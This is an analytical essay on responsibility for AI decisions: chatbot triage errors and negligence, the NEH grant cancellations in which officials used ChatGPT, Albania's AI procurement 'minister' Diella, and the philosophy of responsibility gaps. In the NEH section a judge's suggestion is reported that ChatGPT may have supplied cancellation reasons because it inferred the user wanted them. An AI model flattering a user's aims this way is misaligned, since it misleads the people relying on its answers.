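A person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. An error rate is mainly relevant to the second point, as evidence of what the company should have known and whether it could have done better.

The 52% rate is a weak basis for a claim because the defense can call Fraile Navarro and colleagues to dispute it. A claimant with asthma would do better to rely on the narrower finding that the service told patients with one kind of worsening asthma attack to wait. OpenAI has had published notice of that finding since February 2026, and the models the critics tested missed the symptom-only version of the case in every format. The defense could still cite the auditing doctor's view that waiting was acceptable, but courts are used to experts who disagree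 about one patient's treatment and can decide that question without settling the overall rate.

Comparisons with other systems may matter more than the error rate itself. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot, missed 12.5% of emergencies on the same benchmark and none of those that came with test results, which suggests a safer product was feasible. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and none of its studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the tools. The studies defined under-triage differently, so the range is only a rough guide to what is normal. In a newer test on respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases,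 compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. OpenAI could cite that result as evidence that its current models are at least as careful as its competitors'.

None of these figures shows what happened to a particular patient. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026 (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT told him his dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure were not yet serious, and that he should stay in his recliner until he had had eight to ten more episodes. It alleges that blood clots blocked arteries in his lungs a couple of weeks later, on 13 July 2025. OpenAI says that its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals.

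If the complaint describes the messages accurately, Winters can show what ChatGPT advised without an error rate. He still needs evidence of what OpenAI knew or should have known by the summer of 2025, and a January 2026 study of a different product cannot provide it. He also has to show that he would have sought care in time if ChatGPT had advised it.

OpenAI's continuous updates may well have made ChatGPT Health safer, but they also make evidence harder to get, because an injured patient may be unable to test the version that advised her. The company can keep a copy of that version and its own test results. A duty to preserve both would help claimants more than settling whether the error rate was 17% or 52%.

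## The United States humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

In April 2025 the United States government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million in total. Two officials had used ChatGPT to help justify the cuts and kept its answer about each project in a spreadsheet. Grantees sued and obtained the spreadsheet, emails and sworn testimony. An injured patient is likely to have far less evidence about a conversation with a chatbot.

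The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that Congress created in 1965. Colleen McMahon, the judge in the case, describes the agency's usual procedure in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Expert panels, staff and a council made up mostly of private citizens review each application before the agency's chair decides. The agency almost never terminated a grant. One senior official could recall only "a couple" of terminations in about two decades, all because recipients had broken the terms.

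### From the spreadsheet to the letters

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A". The acting chair, Michael McDonald, testified that the ratings were meant to identify grants for possible termination, but a rating did not by itself cancel a grant.

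On 12 March McDonald and his colleague Adam Wolfson met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut spending. Fox and Cavanaugh were both in their twenties, and neither had managed grants. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". His search terms did not include "white" or "heterosexual", according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), which sets out the grantees' evidence with references to the court exhibits.

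The next day Wolfson sent over the staff ratings. Staff had rated 1,162 grants "N/A". Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed it to begin with yes or no, add a brief explanation and use fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI in the prompt, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

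ChatGPT answered "yes" for all the projects in this table.

| Project | Part of ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| An edition of all surviving inscribed laws from classical Rome | "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | "preserving and celebrating the historic architecture and culture" |
| Digitizing recordings of Boston Pops concerts | "sharing valuable cultural heritage" |
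| Digitizing old medical books with movable flaps | "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts" |
| Digitizing African American newspapers from California | "preserving and sharing underrepresented voices" |

The wording of the question probably explains many of these answers. Fox asked whether projects related to diversity "at all", and most humanities projects do at least a little, because they concern some group's culture or history. A "yes" could therefore be defensible but useless for deciding whether to cancel a grant. McMahon raises another possibility, that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that the user wanted reasons to cancel and supplied them. This is plausible, but testing it would require running the same descriptions with a neutral prompt.

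ChatGPT's explanations can't establish why it answered "yes" or "no", because the prompt required the answer first. Unless the model reasoned before it replied, it wrote each explanation to fit an answer it had already given.

Fox then built a list of 1,057 grants to cancel. It consisted of every grant that staff had rated as having high, medium or low DEI involvement, plus those that ChatGPT had labelled as DEI. In a column headed "DEI Rationale", he either noted that NEH had identified DEI involvement or pasted in ChatGPT's explanation word for word. Nobody at NEH knew that a chatbot had written these explanations.

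That left about 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had connected with DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh presumed these were wasteful and cancelled them too, unless they fitted the administration's priorities. McDonald and Wolfson could propose exceptions only for grants about the American Revolution or grants whose cancellation would reflect badly on the administration, and they could not propose one for any grant marked DEI. About 40 grants survived, many of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

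ChatGPT's answers therefore changed the outcome for relatively few projects. If the 400 were all among the 1,162 that Fox had put to ChatGPT, it answered "yes" for about 760, or roughly two in three. Every grant with a "yes" was cancelled, as were about nine in ten of those with a "no". If ChatGPT had answered "no" every time and officials had still spared one grant in ten, about 76 more would have survived. For the rest, its answers mainly supplied a written reason for cancellations that would have happened anyway.

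On 31 March Fox pressed McDonald to agree to a plan, writing that "we're getting pressure from the top on this". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald replied on 1 April that the agency considered the projects its staff had rated "N/A" to be "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He wrote that funding should continue where the stated rationale showed no DEI component. But he conceded that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

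Fox drafted the termination letters with a DOGE lawyer, typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom and sent them from an email account outside the agency's official system. McDonald had allowed the use of his name but had not approved each termination. The letters all used much the same text, and the version that McMahon reproduces does not mention DEI or ChatGPT. It relies on an executive order that does not mention NEH. On 3 April Fox reported that 1,208 of the 1,220 letters to organizations had arrived. The agency's chief information officer told one group of grantees that staff like himself "didn't realize it was happening".

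### Who could have stopped the terminations

ChatGPT only advised, as in the first of the four arrangements in the hospital example. It had no access to the email account or the grant payments, and nothing happened to a grantee until Fox sent a letter. He and Cavanaugh could have stopped any termination before then or withdrawn the letter afterwards, but they chose not to use this override.

They had time to check the answers. At no more than 120 characters each, the 1,162 replies total at most about 23,000 words, which a person can read in under two hours. Almost three weeks passed between the first meeting and the main batch of letters. Yet McMahon found no example of Fox disagreeing with one of ChatGPT's explanations and sparing the grant.

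More careful reading might not have saved many grants, because Fox agreed with answers that others found absurd or offensive. Asked about a documentary on Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust, he testified that it was "inherently related to DEI" because it concerned marginalized female voices. Having a person approve each decision protects others from a model's mistakes only if the approver sees them as mistakes. Fox was looking for grants to cancel, and he lost nothing when ChatGPT wrongly answered "yes".

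McDonald had the legal authority that Fox and Cavanaugh lacked, and he recognized that some of the explanations made no sense, even without knowing their source. McMahon concludes that he was "powerless" in practice and that his name on the letters was a "fig leaf". The emails support her conclusion, since Fox had asked whether McDonald was "no longer interested" in a way that implied the terminations would go ahead regardless. McDonald could still have refused to let his name be used. That might not have stopped the letters, but they would no longer have appeared to come from the one official entitled to send them.

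### Three reasons the terminations were unlawful

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the facts that mattered. She held that the terminations violated the rights to free speech and equal protection, and exceeded DOGE's legal authority.

A government may choose what it says itself, but when it funds private speech, it may not withdraw the money because it dislikes the views expressed. McMahon's free speech ruling therefore depends on the holding that NEH grants fund private speech. Congress set up the agency to encourage freedom of thought, funded work does not necessarily represent the agency's views under its grant terms, and recipients may copyright what they produce.

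The government replied that it has no duty to subsidize every kind of speech, citing Supreme Court decisions that upheld limits on public funding for lobbying and abortion. McMahon found those cases different because Congress itself had set the limits. Here Congress had done nearly the opposite, directing NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures and to give "particular regard" to underrepresented scholars.

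McMahon also considered it irrelevant that many of the DEI labels were wrong. An edition of Roman laws expresses no view on diversity, but officials cancelled its grant because they thought it was connected with ideas they disfavored, and that motive was enough. A deployer therefore can't defeat this kind of claim by showing that its model misclassified the project.

Other judges may define viewpoint discrimination more narrowly. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that judges on a different federal appeals court seemed skeptical of a nonprofit's free speech challenge to cuts in its education grants. That case concerns another program, and the decision will not bind the court that hears the NEH appeal.

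The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that, on equal protection, McMahon found the government had explicitly classified grants by race, sex, religion and other characteristics without a rational connection to any legitimate interest. Fox had testified that he considered any grant about a particular minority group to be DEI. The grantees pointed out that ChatGPT never marked a grant as DEI because it concerned white people, men or another majority group.

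On legal authority, McMahon found that Congress gave the power to award grants to the NEH chair and gave DOGE no power over them. The government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was "purely advisory". McDonald testified that he had been the "final decider", but his email contradicted him. He also could not explain why a study of Jewish federation records survived, or why a project on Virginia in the Revolutionary era survived when other projects related to inclusiveness were cancelled. McMahon took this as a sign that McDonald had not made the decisions.

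### The argument that ChatGPT did it

According to McMahon, the government also argued that any classification by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT, not the government. In the passage she quotes from its brief, the government says more mildly that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of the grants and "inform DEI rationale". She compared the argument to the comedian Flip Wilson's line "The devil made me do it" and to lawyers blaming AI for invented cases in their briefs.

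She rejects it mainly because people at DOGE chose ChatGPT, wrote the prompt, decided that a connection with DEI would count against a grant, and then adopted the answers without any meaningful review. ChatGPT was therefore "the Government's chosen instrument", and its involvement was no excuse. McMahon adds that Fox agreed with ChatGPT's classifications, so the argument would have failed even if the law treated the two as separate.

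This answer to the argument is sound, but it settles less about AI than it may seem to, because each of McMahon's reasons depends on something a person did. Suppose an official had instead told an agent to cut spending by a third, and the agent had chosen mostly projects about minorities and cancelled them itself. Nobody would have written a test based on viewpoint or read and adopted the agent's reasons. A free speech claim depends heavily on why the government withdrew the money, so a court would have to find the motive in the agent's output or in the official's failure to check it. McMahon's statement that there is "no distinction to be drawn here" between the government and ChatGPT could cover that case, but her reasons for it do not.

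All three findings would very probably have been the same without ChatGPT. DOGE would have lacked authority even if Fox had read every application himself. His keyword search and the staff ratings had already sorted grants by subject without a chatbot. The timing of the case is better evidence. In July 2025 McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations because the free speech claim was likely to succeed, before she had any evidence of how DOGE had used ChatGPT.

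McMahon did not decide the claim that would have tested the use of AI most directly. The grantees argued that the government broke the Administrative Procedure Act by cancelling grants en masse without considering each one. The Act is the main law on how federal agencies make decisions, and it lets courts overturn decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". A court deciding this claim could ask whether a one-line answer to a question with an undefined term is an adequate reason to end a grant. McMahon did not reach it because recent Supreme Court orders cast doubt on whether her court could hear it, and because winning it would have given the grantees no further relief. Her ruling therefore doesn't settle whether an official with proper authority and a lawful aim may rely on answers like these.

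ChatGPT made the case easier to prove in one respect. A person can reject a project they dislike without writing down why, but Fox's spreadsheet recorded the question he had asked ChatGPT and its answer for each grant. The government did not volunteer this record. It first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and released about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered it to in December 2025. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Video-Recorded Deposition of Justin Fox* (2026), Fox testified that Signal, which he used with DOGE colleagues on his personal phone, had automatically deleted their messages. He also said he had not used that phone for NEH work.

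### What the grantees have received

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the terminations and barred it from enforcing them or giving the money to anyone else. The order covers the whole class of affected grantees, not only those who sued. However, it does not require immediate payment, as Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* notes. Under federal law, grantees generally have to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims to enforce a contractual right to payment. *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports a similar distinction by another appeals court in August 2026, which blocked a mass freeze on environmental and other grants but held that agencies could not be forced to pay them out.

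In August McMahon also ordered the government to hold back 2.5% of the grant money for a possible award to the grantees' lawyers, who had asked for 15%.

The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the appeal was still pending in late August. If the government wins on free speech and equal protection but loses on DOGE's lack of authority, the terminations will still be unlawful. The scholarly associations among the plaintiffs have a separate appeal over NEH offices and programs that the government closed (ACLS, *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*, 2026).

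Fox and Cavanaugh had to explain their decisions under oath, but the grantees sued them only in their official capacities and did not seek damages from them personally. A court order also cannot restore the time grantees lost. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant to write a book about a temple theft and says the agency required her to take a year's leave for it. Her grant was to run from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, so the grant period had ended a week before McMahon ruled.

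## Albania's AI minister for public procurement

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, publicly promised that an AI system would take over decisions about state money, whereas the two officials who used ChatGPT to help cancel the humanities grants did not tell the agency's staff. When Rama presented his new cabinet on 11 September 2025, he introduced one member as Diella, Albanian for "sun", a computer-generated woman in traditional dress. bne IntelliNews's *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025) reported that Diella would oversee all public procurement, the process by which the state chooses its suppliers. The law firm Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes the promised job as assessing each bid independently and objectively.

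Rama said this would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the European Commission has repeatedly named corrupt procurement as an obstacle. Rama did not say whether a person would check Diella's assessments or be able to change them.

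### What the decree says

Diella has never legally been a minister. On 12 September, President Bajram Begaj signed a decree appointing Rama as prime minister. According to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, Article 2 also gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence". A second decree named sixteen people as ministers, but not Diella. The Albanian Government's cabinet list mentions Diella only in the entry for Rama.

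The president's office said that Article 2 "assigns the Prime Minister a specific function" (Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*). When journalists asked Begaj whether this violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to Courthouse News. Calling it one would have been hard to defend, because the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, as Akin notes. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW (*Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister*, 2025) that an AI minister has no constitutional basis, because a minister must be a person accountable to citizens.

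The opposition Democratic Party announced that it would challenge the decree in the Constitutional Court (Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*). It also objected to a change in parliament's rules that the governing Socialists had pushed through on 16 September, which the court unanimously annulled in February 2026 (Constitutional Court of Albania's *Periodical Bulletin of Decisions*, 2026). But that case was about the number of parliamentary committees and how little time members had to read the proposal. The court's summaries of its rulings on laws and similar acts from January to April 2026 include none on Diella.

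### The chatbot, the avatar and the tenders

The name Diella refers to a chatbot that helps citizens, an avatar that makes speeches and a planned system for tenders, but only the chatbot and the avatar have a public record.

Diella launched as a chatbot in January 2025 on e-Albania, the state's portal for public services. Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). By September 2025 it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to the Albanian Government's profile of Diella. Sealing these documents is the closest Diella has come to an official act, but issuing a standard document takes far less judgment than choosing a contractor. The profile's description of Diella's mission does not mention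 tenders.

The avatar has mostly brought publicity. Rama had a video of it shown in parliament, and in October 2025 he announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 AI assistants, one for each Socialist member (McCarthy Tétrault (2025)). In February 2026 Diella won an award for government innovation in Dubai. Shehu (2026) points out in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that other people may write the avatar's script.

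No public record shows Diella scoring a bid, ranking bidders or awarding a contract. DW found no evidence of a real decision-making role in October 2025, and an IT expert told Shehu the same in February 2026. Rama has said, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" (Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*). He said this while presenting a platform that would use AI to process startups' grant applications, so AI may influence public spending through grants before it does through tenders.

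In late 2026 the government still described AI in procurement as a plan. In October, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, had said its use would start that autumn. An undated government notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her target as the autumn of the following year. On 11 November, 24 Orë's *Rama* (2026) reported that a procurement process run entirely by AI was still an aim.

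Six days later Rama presented a new system of centralized purchasing. AI will analyze risk, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026), and Diella will help businesses, according to Kiko's *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, is due to join it soon (Kokonozi, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, 2026). Flagging risks and helping bidders are much smaller jobs than the one Rama announced in 2025. If officials still choose the winners, the system will only advise them.

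### The investigation of the agency that built Diella

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against an alleged criminal network inside AKSHI, and a court placed the agency's director general and deputy director under house arrest. According to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025), prosecutors suspect them of belonging to a group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders. The court also issued arrest warrants for the group's two alleged leaders, who evaded the police.

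Prosecutors allege that officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, and that the group threatened competing companies into withdrawing their appeals. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) relays these details from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Diella's development was not among the tenders allegedly affected.

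By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted any of them. Courts had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. The investigation was still open in mid-September, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

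### Whether an AI official can be bribed

Rama argues that Diella, unlike an official, cannot be bribed or intimidated and has no friends to favor. This is a serious argument in Albania, where several former ministers were in prison or on trial when he made it. If Diella scored every bid, a company could no longer win by paying the official who used to do the scoring.

But the company could pay somebody who controls the model. Kayser-Bril argues in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that people could change Diella's code or tamper with its training data to favor certain bidders "without leaving a trace". A small change might be enough. Suppose a tender gives 70% of the marks for price and 30% for quality. Bidder A scores 100 for price and 70 for quality, a total of 91. Bidder B scores 90 for both, a total of 90, and loses. If somebody adds a line praising experience with government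 systems to the model's instructions, and B's quality score rises from 90 to 94 as a result, B's total becomes 91.2 and B wins, even though the published weights have not changed.

Such a change could also affect every tender the system scores, whereas a bribed official usually handles only a few. Replacing many evaluators with one system leaves fewer people to bribe, but makes each remaining person worth more to a briber. The AKSHI case is relevant because AKSHI developed Diella and runs the portal it works on, although the case does not cover Diella's development. If the allegations are true, companies corrupted the kind of people who would configure an AI evaluator.

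Kayser-Bril's "without leaving a trace" is too strong as a general claim, because software can record every instruction and score, just as the spreadsheet in the humanities grants case preserved ChatGPT's answers. Whether such records would expose tampering depends on who keeps them. If AKSHI controls both the system and its logs, a corrupt insider could alter both. If an independent body kept a copy of the instructions and reran a sample of tenders, a hidden preference would be much harder to maintain, though tampered training data would still be difficult to find. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but as of August 2026 it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

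Even an unbiased evaluator can only score the bids it receives. Prosecutors suspect three businessmen of helping the alleged AKSHI scheme through fictitious invoices and sham bids in tenders. If a favored company's only rivals are sham bidders, a fair model will still choose that company. An AI evaluator would therefore help by removing one opportunity for bribery, but it would leave several others and fall far short of "100 percent".

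### Who answers for an award

Under Albania's 2020 public procurement law, contracts are awarded by the contracting authority, which is the ministry, municipality or agency that is buying. Its officials sign for the award, and Article 2 of the decree does not transfer their powers to Diella or to Rama. If a contracting authority ever relied on Diella's ranking, its officials would still be answerable for the award. They could say they had trusted a system for which the prime minister was responsible, while he could point out that he had not signed the contract. Requiring officials to give their own reasons for each award would make it harder to shift blame this way.

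Rama answers to parliament for Diella. On 18 September 2025, he told members that the decree made Diella part of his responsibility, so it could address them only during his speaking time (Albanian Government). He then played a video, which members could not question, that included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". Opposition members banged on their desks, the speaker cut the debate short, and the session ended after 25 minutes, according to Fortune (2025). The opposition boycotted the vote, and the government's program passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. Parliament therefore approved the program without examining what Diella would do or who would supervise it.

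A year later Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that no algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility, and that every decision affecting the public must have a legal mandate, a human institution and "a name that can be called to answer" behind it (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)). The principle is sound and fits the decree much better than the original announcement. It also matters for punishment, because prosecutors can charge a human minister who rigs a tender but not Diella. In another case from February 2026, the Constitutional Court held that ministers' immunity does not shield them from criminal law.

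A losing bidder can complain to Albania's Public Procurement Commission and then go to the administrative courts. To show that an evaluation broke the tender's published criteria, the bidder needs to know how the evaluator scored each bid. If a model did the scoring, the bidder would also need to know its instructions and which version was used, but DW reported that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. The AKSHI allegations raise a more basic problem, because a right of appeal is little use to a bidder who was threatened into withdrawing, and a better evaluator would not protect that bidder either.

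If an award is unlawful, the state is the party most likely to pay compensation. Article 44 of the constitution guarantees compensation for damage caused by unlawful acts of state bodies, and a contracting authority that used Diella would still be a state body. The state's ability to recover the money from AKSHI's officials or technology suppliers would depend on their conduct and contracts. No bidder has tested this, because there is no documented award by Diella to challenge.

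The one known lawsuit over Diella concerns its face and voice, which belong to the actor Anila Bisha. She says she agreed in December 2024 that they could be used on e-Albania for a year, and that nobody told her they would be used for a minister. Bisha is seeking €1 million in damages, and the government says her claim has no basis. Shehu reports that she is suing the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, the company that helped produce the avatar, and Rama.

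## Whether an autonomous decision can leave nobody responsible

Rama told the United Nations that every public decision needs a human name behind it. A government can always name someone, but that person may not deserve blame for harm done by a machine that nobody fully controlled. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the idea of such a gap, in which nobody deserves the blame, long before language models could act on anyone's behalf.

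### Matthias's argument

With one step that Matthias's critics and followers usually spell out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A person deserves blame for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it and could foresee what it would do.
2. A learning machine can change its own rules while it runs, so its manufacturer and operator can neither control nor predict some of its actions.
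3. The manufacturer and the operator therefore do not deserve blame for those actions.
4. The machine does not deserve blame either, because it is not a moral agent.
5. Nobody, then, deserves blame for those actions.

Most accounts of moral responsibility require both control and foresight, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Porter, Ryan, Morgan and colleagues (2025) note in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* that there is also wide agreement that machines are not moral agents. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the related assumption that punishing a machine makes no sense. But even if punishing or retraining a machine stopped it from repeating an action, that would not show that the machine had done wrong.

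The weak point in Matthias's argument is its claim about learning. He had in mind machines that change their own rules while in use, but developers usually fix a language model's internal settings before release. Language models are unpredictable for other reasons, but the laboratory tests of list order and risk showed that a deployer can find out beforehand what kinds of error to expect, though not when they will happen.

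Foreseeing the kind of harm that might occur is often enough for ordinary blame. We blame a man who lets a vicious dog loose in a park even though he cannot predict whom it will bite. Matthias's argument fully succeeds only where the people involved could not have foreseen even the kind of harm that occurred.

Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

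### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who should answer for an autonomous weapon that commits what we would normally call a war crime, such as bombing soldiers who are trying to surrender. The designers built it to make its own choices, and may have warned the army that some of these would be bad. The commanding officer sent it into battle but did not pick the target. Nobody can punish the machine. Sparrow objects to blaming the officer anyway, because officers would then answer for "actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

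Sparrow therefore thinks it is wrong to use these weapons, while Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to give up learning machines. Sparrow's conclusion also requires the premise that it is wrong to kill in war unless somebody can answer for the deaths. This cannot be a general rule about risk, because a vaccination program may kill a few people through rare allergic reactions that are nobody's fault, and we don't usually think that makes the program wrong. The bombing differs because it would have been a crime if a soldier had chosen to do it. A responsibility gap, unlike an accident, requires a decision that would be wrongful if a person had made it.

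Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that armies can already settle responsibility through the chain of command. The officer decides where to send the weapon and within what limits, and superiors decide whether the army should have it. Each can answer for their own decision even if none chose the target. A hospital also has a hierarchy, so if this reply works in any setting, it should work there.

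### The last intensive-care bed

Suppose a hospital lets a language-model agent allocate its intensive-care beds at night. One night, Ruth, who has sepsis, and Daniel, who has severe pneumonia, both need the only free bed. The agent's instructions are to choose the patient who would benefit more. It finds an old note recording that Ruth does not want intensive care, overlooks a newer one in which she changed her mind, and gives the bed to Daniel.

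The nurse on Ruth's ward gets the message at 2:41. She knows the old note is out of date, but the system does not let her cancel the decision. She rings the consultant on call, who does not ring back until 3:05. By then porters have moved Daniel into the bed, and moving him out would endanger his life. Ruth dies before morning.

A doctor who ignored a patient's latest wishes would have made a serious error, so this was not just bad luck.

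The hospital had tested the agent on records from 200 past nights when beds ran short. The agent made 6 serious errors, while the consultants who had decided on those nights had made 10. With about 100 such nights a year, the hospital could expect 3 serious errors annually from the agent instead of 5 from the consultants. The developer had also warned customers that the model sometimes relies on outdated notes.

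### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps, which can occur separately. The table applies them to Ruth's death.

| Gap | What is missing | In Ruth's case | What could close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody seems to be at fault for her death | Clear duties, assigned before deployment, that someone can be at fault for neglecting |
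| Moral accountability | People who can explain their part to those they deal with | The nurse cannot tell the family why Ruth lost the bed | Staff who understand the agent, and a record they can read |
| Public accountability | Institutions that can explain their decisions to the public | The hospital's board cannot say how it allocates beds | Published rules, audits and an inquiry with access to the records |
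| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm, and who can and want to do it | Nobody checked how the agent handled old notes | A named role with training, time and the power to switch the agent off |

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Software that explains the agent's choice might identify which misleading note led to it, which would help the nurse and the board, but it would not show that anyone had done wrong. Compensating the family would not by itself close any of the four gaps, although having to pay might give the hospital a reason to close some. The gap in active responsibility matters most for the next patient, and the hospital can close it without deciding whom to blame for Ruth's death. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing for "meaningful human control", which covers the organization as well as the software.

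### Blame for the decision to deploy

A drunk driver may have no control over the car when it leaves the road, but we blame him for the choice he made earlier, in the bar, when he did have control. Similarly, the hospital could not control the agent at 2:40, but it had plenty of control when it set the agent up, and its own test had shown that the agent would make errors.

The hospital has a reasonable defense, because the agent made fewer errors than the consultants. Deploying a safer system is not wrong merely because it sometimes fails. If that defense succeeds, the hospital is not to blame for deploying the agent, and again nobody is responsible.

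But the defense compares the agent only with the old practice. Suppose the hospital could have required the consultant to confirm each choice by phone, and that this would have caught 4 of the 6 errors in the test. Expected serious errors would then fall from three a year to one, in exchange for about a hundred phone calls. A hospital that skipped the calls so that its consultants could sleep took a risk it could have avoided with little effort, and it deserves blame. The defense would hold if waiting for the calls would have killed more patients than it saved.

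Someone who believes in the responsibility gap can still object that this is blame for taking a risk, not for Ruth's death. Another hospital with the same setup and no deaths took the same risk and deserves the same blame. That is true, but the same problem arises without machines. If two drivers text at the wheel and only one hits a child, both took the same risk, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether the driver who hit the child deserves more blame.

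### Taking responsibility without fault

People sometimes take responsibility for harm that was not their fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of him if he shrugged and said that he had driven carefully. He should feel something that a bystander need not, and he may want to make amends.

The hospital's director could likewise visit Ruth's family, say that the hospital caused her death, explain how, and change the system. This would do much to close the gap in moral accountability. It cannot close the gap in culpability, because taking responsibility without being at fault does not make someone guilty.

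This remedy also depends on who volunteers to take responsibility. An institution may volunteer only when it has little to lose, while a conscientious nurse may apologize to the family for what happened on her ward and so take on a burden that belongs to the people who removed the approval step.

### Organizations as responsible agents

Perhaps the hospital itself is to blame. Some philosophers, including Christian List in *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021), treat organizations as agents that can be responsible for what they do. An organization's responsibility, on this view, is more than the sum of its members' faults, as a committee vote can show.

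Suppose three managers on a committee agree to deploy the agent only if it is accurate enough and the night staff can step in when it errs. One manager believes both conditions are met. Another believes only the first is met, and the third believes only the second is. A majority accepts each condition, so the committee approves the agent, although two of the three managers think it should not be deployed.

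The nurse discovered that the staff could not step in. It seems unfair to blame the two managers who opposed deployment overall, and the third may have had decent evidence for her view. But the hospital could have learned from its night nurses that the staff could not step in. So the hospital can be seriously at fault even if none of the three managers is.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Braham and van Hees about group decisions of this kind. A voting procedure that never produces a responsibility gap or "fragmentation", which roughly means that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome, must be a dictatorship. To guarantee that one person always answers for the whole decision, the hospital would therefore have to let that person decide alone. That might be acceptable when the decision is whether to switch an agent on or off.

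*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed AI gap is always one of two older problems. One is the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to the harm that it is hard to assign individual blame. The other is whether a group can be responsible. This seems right in Ruth's case. If the hospital had replaced the agent with a paper scoring form that ignored recent notes, we would face nearly the same questions about the managers and the nurse.

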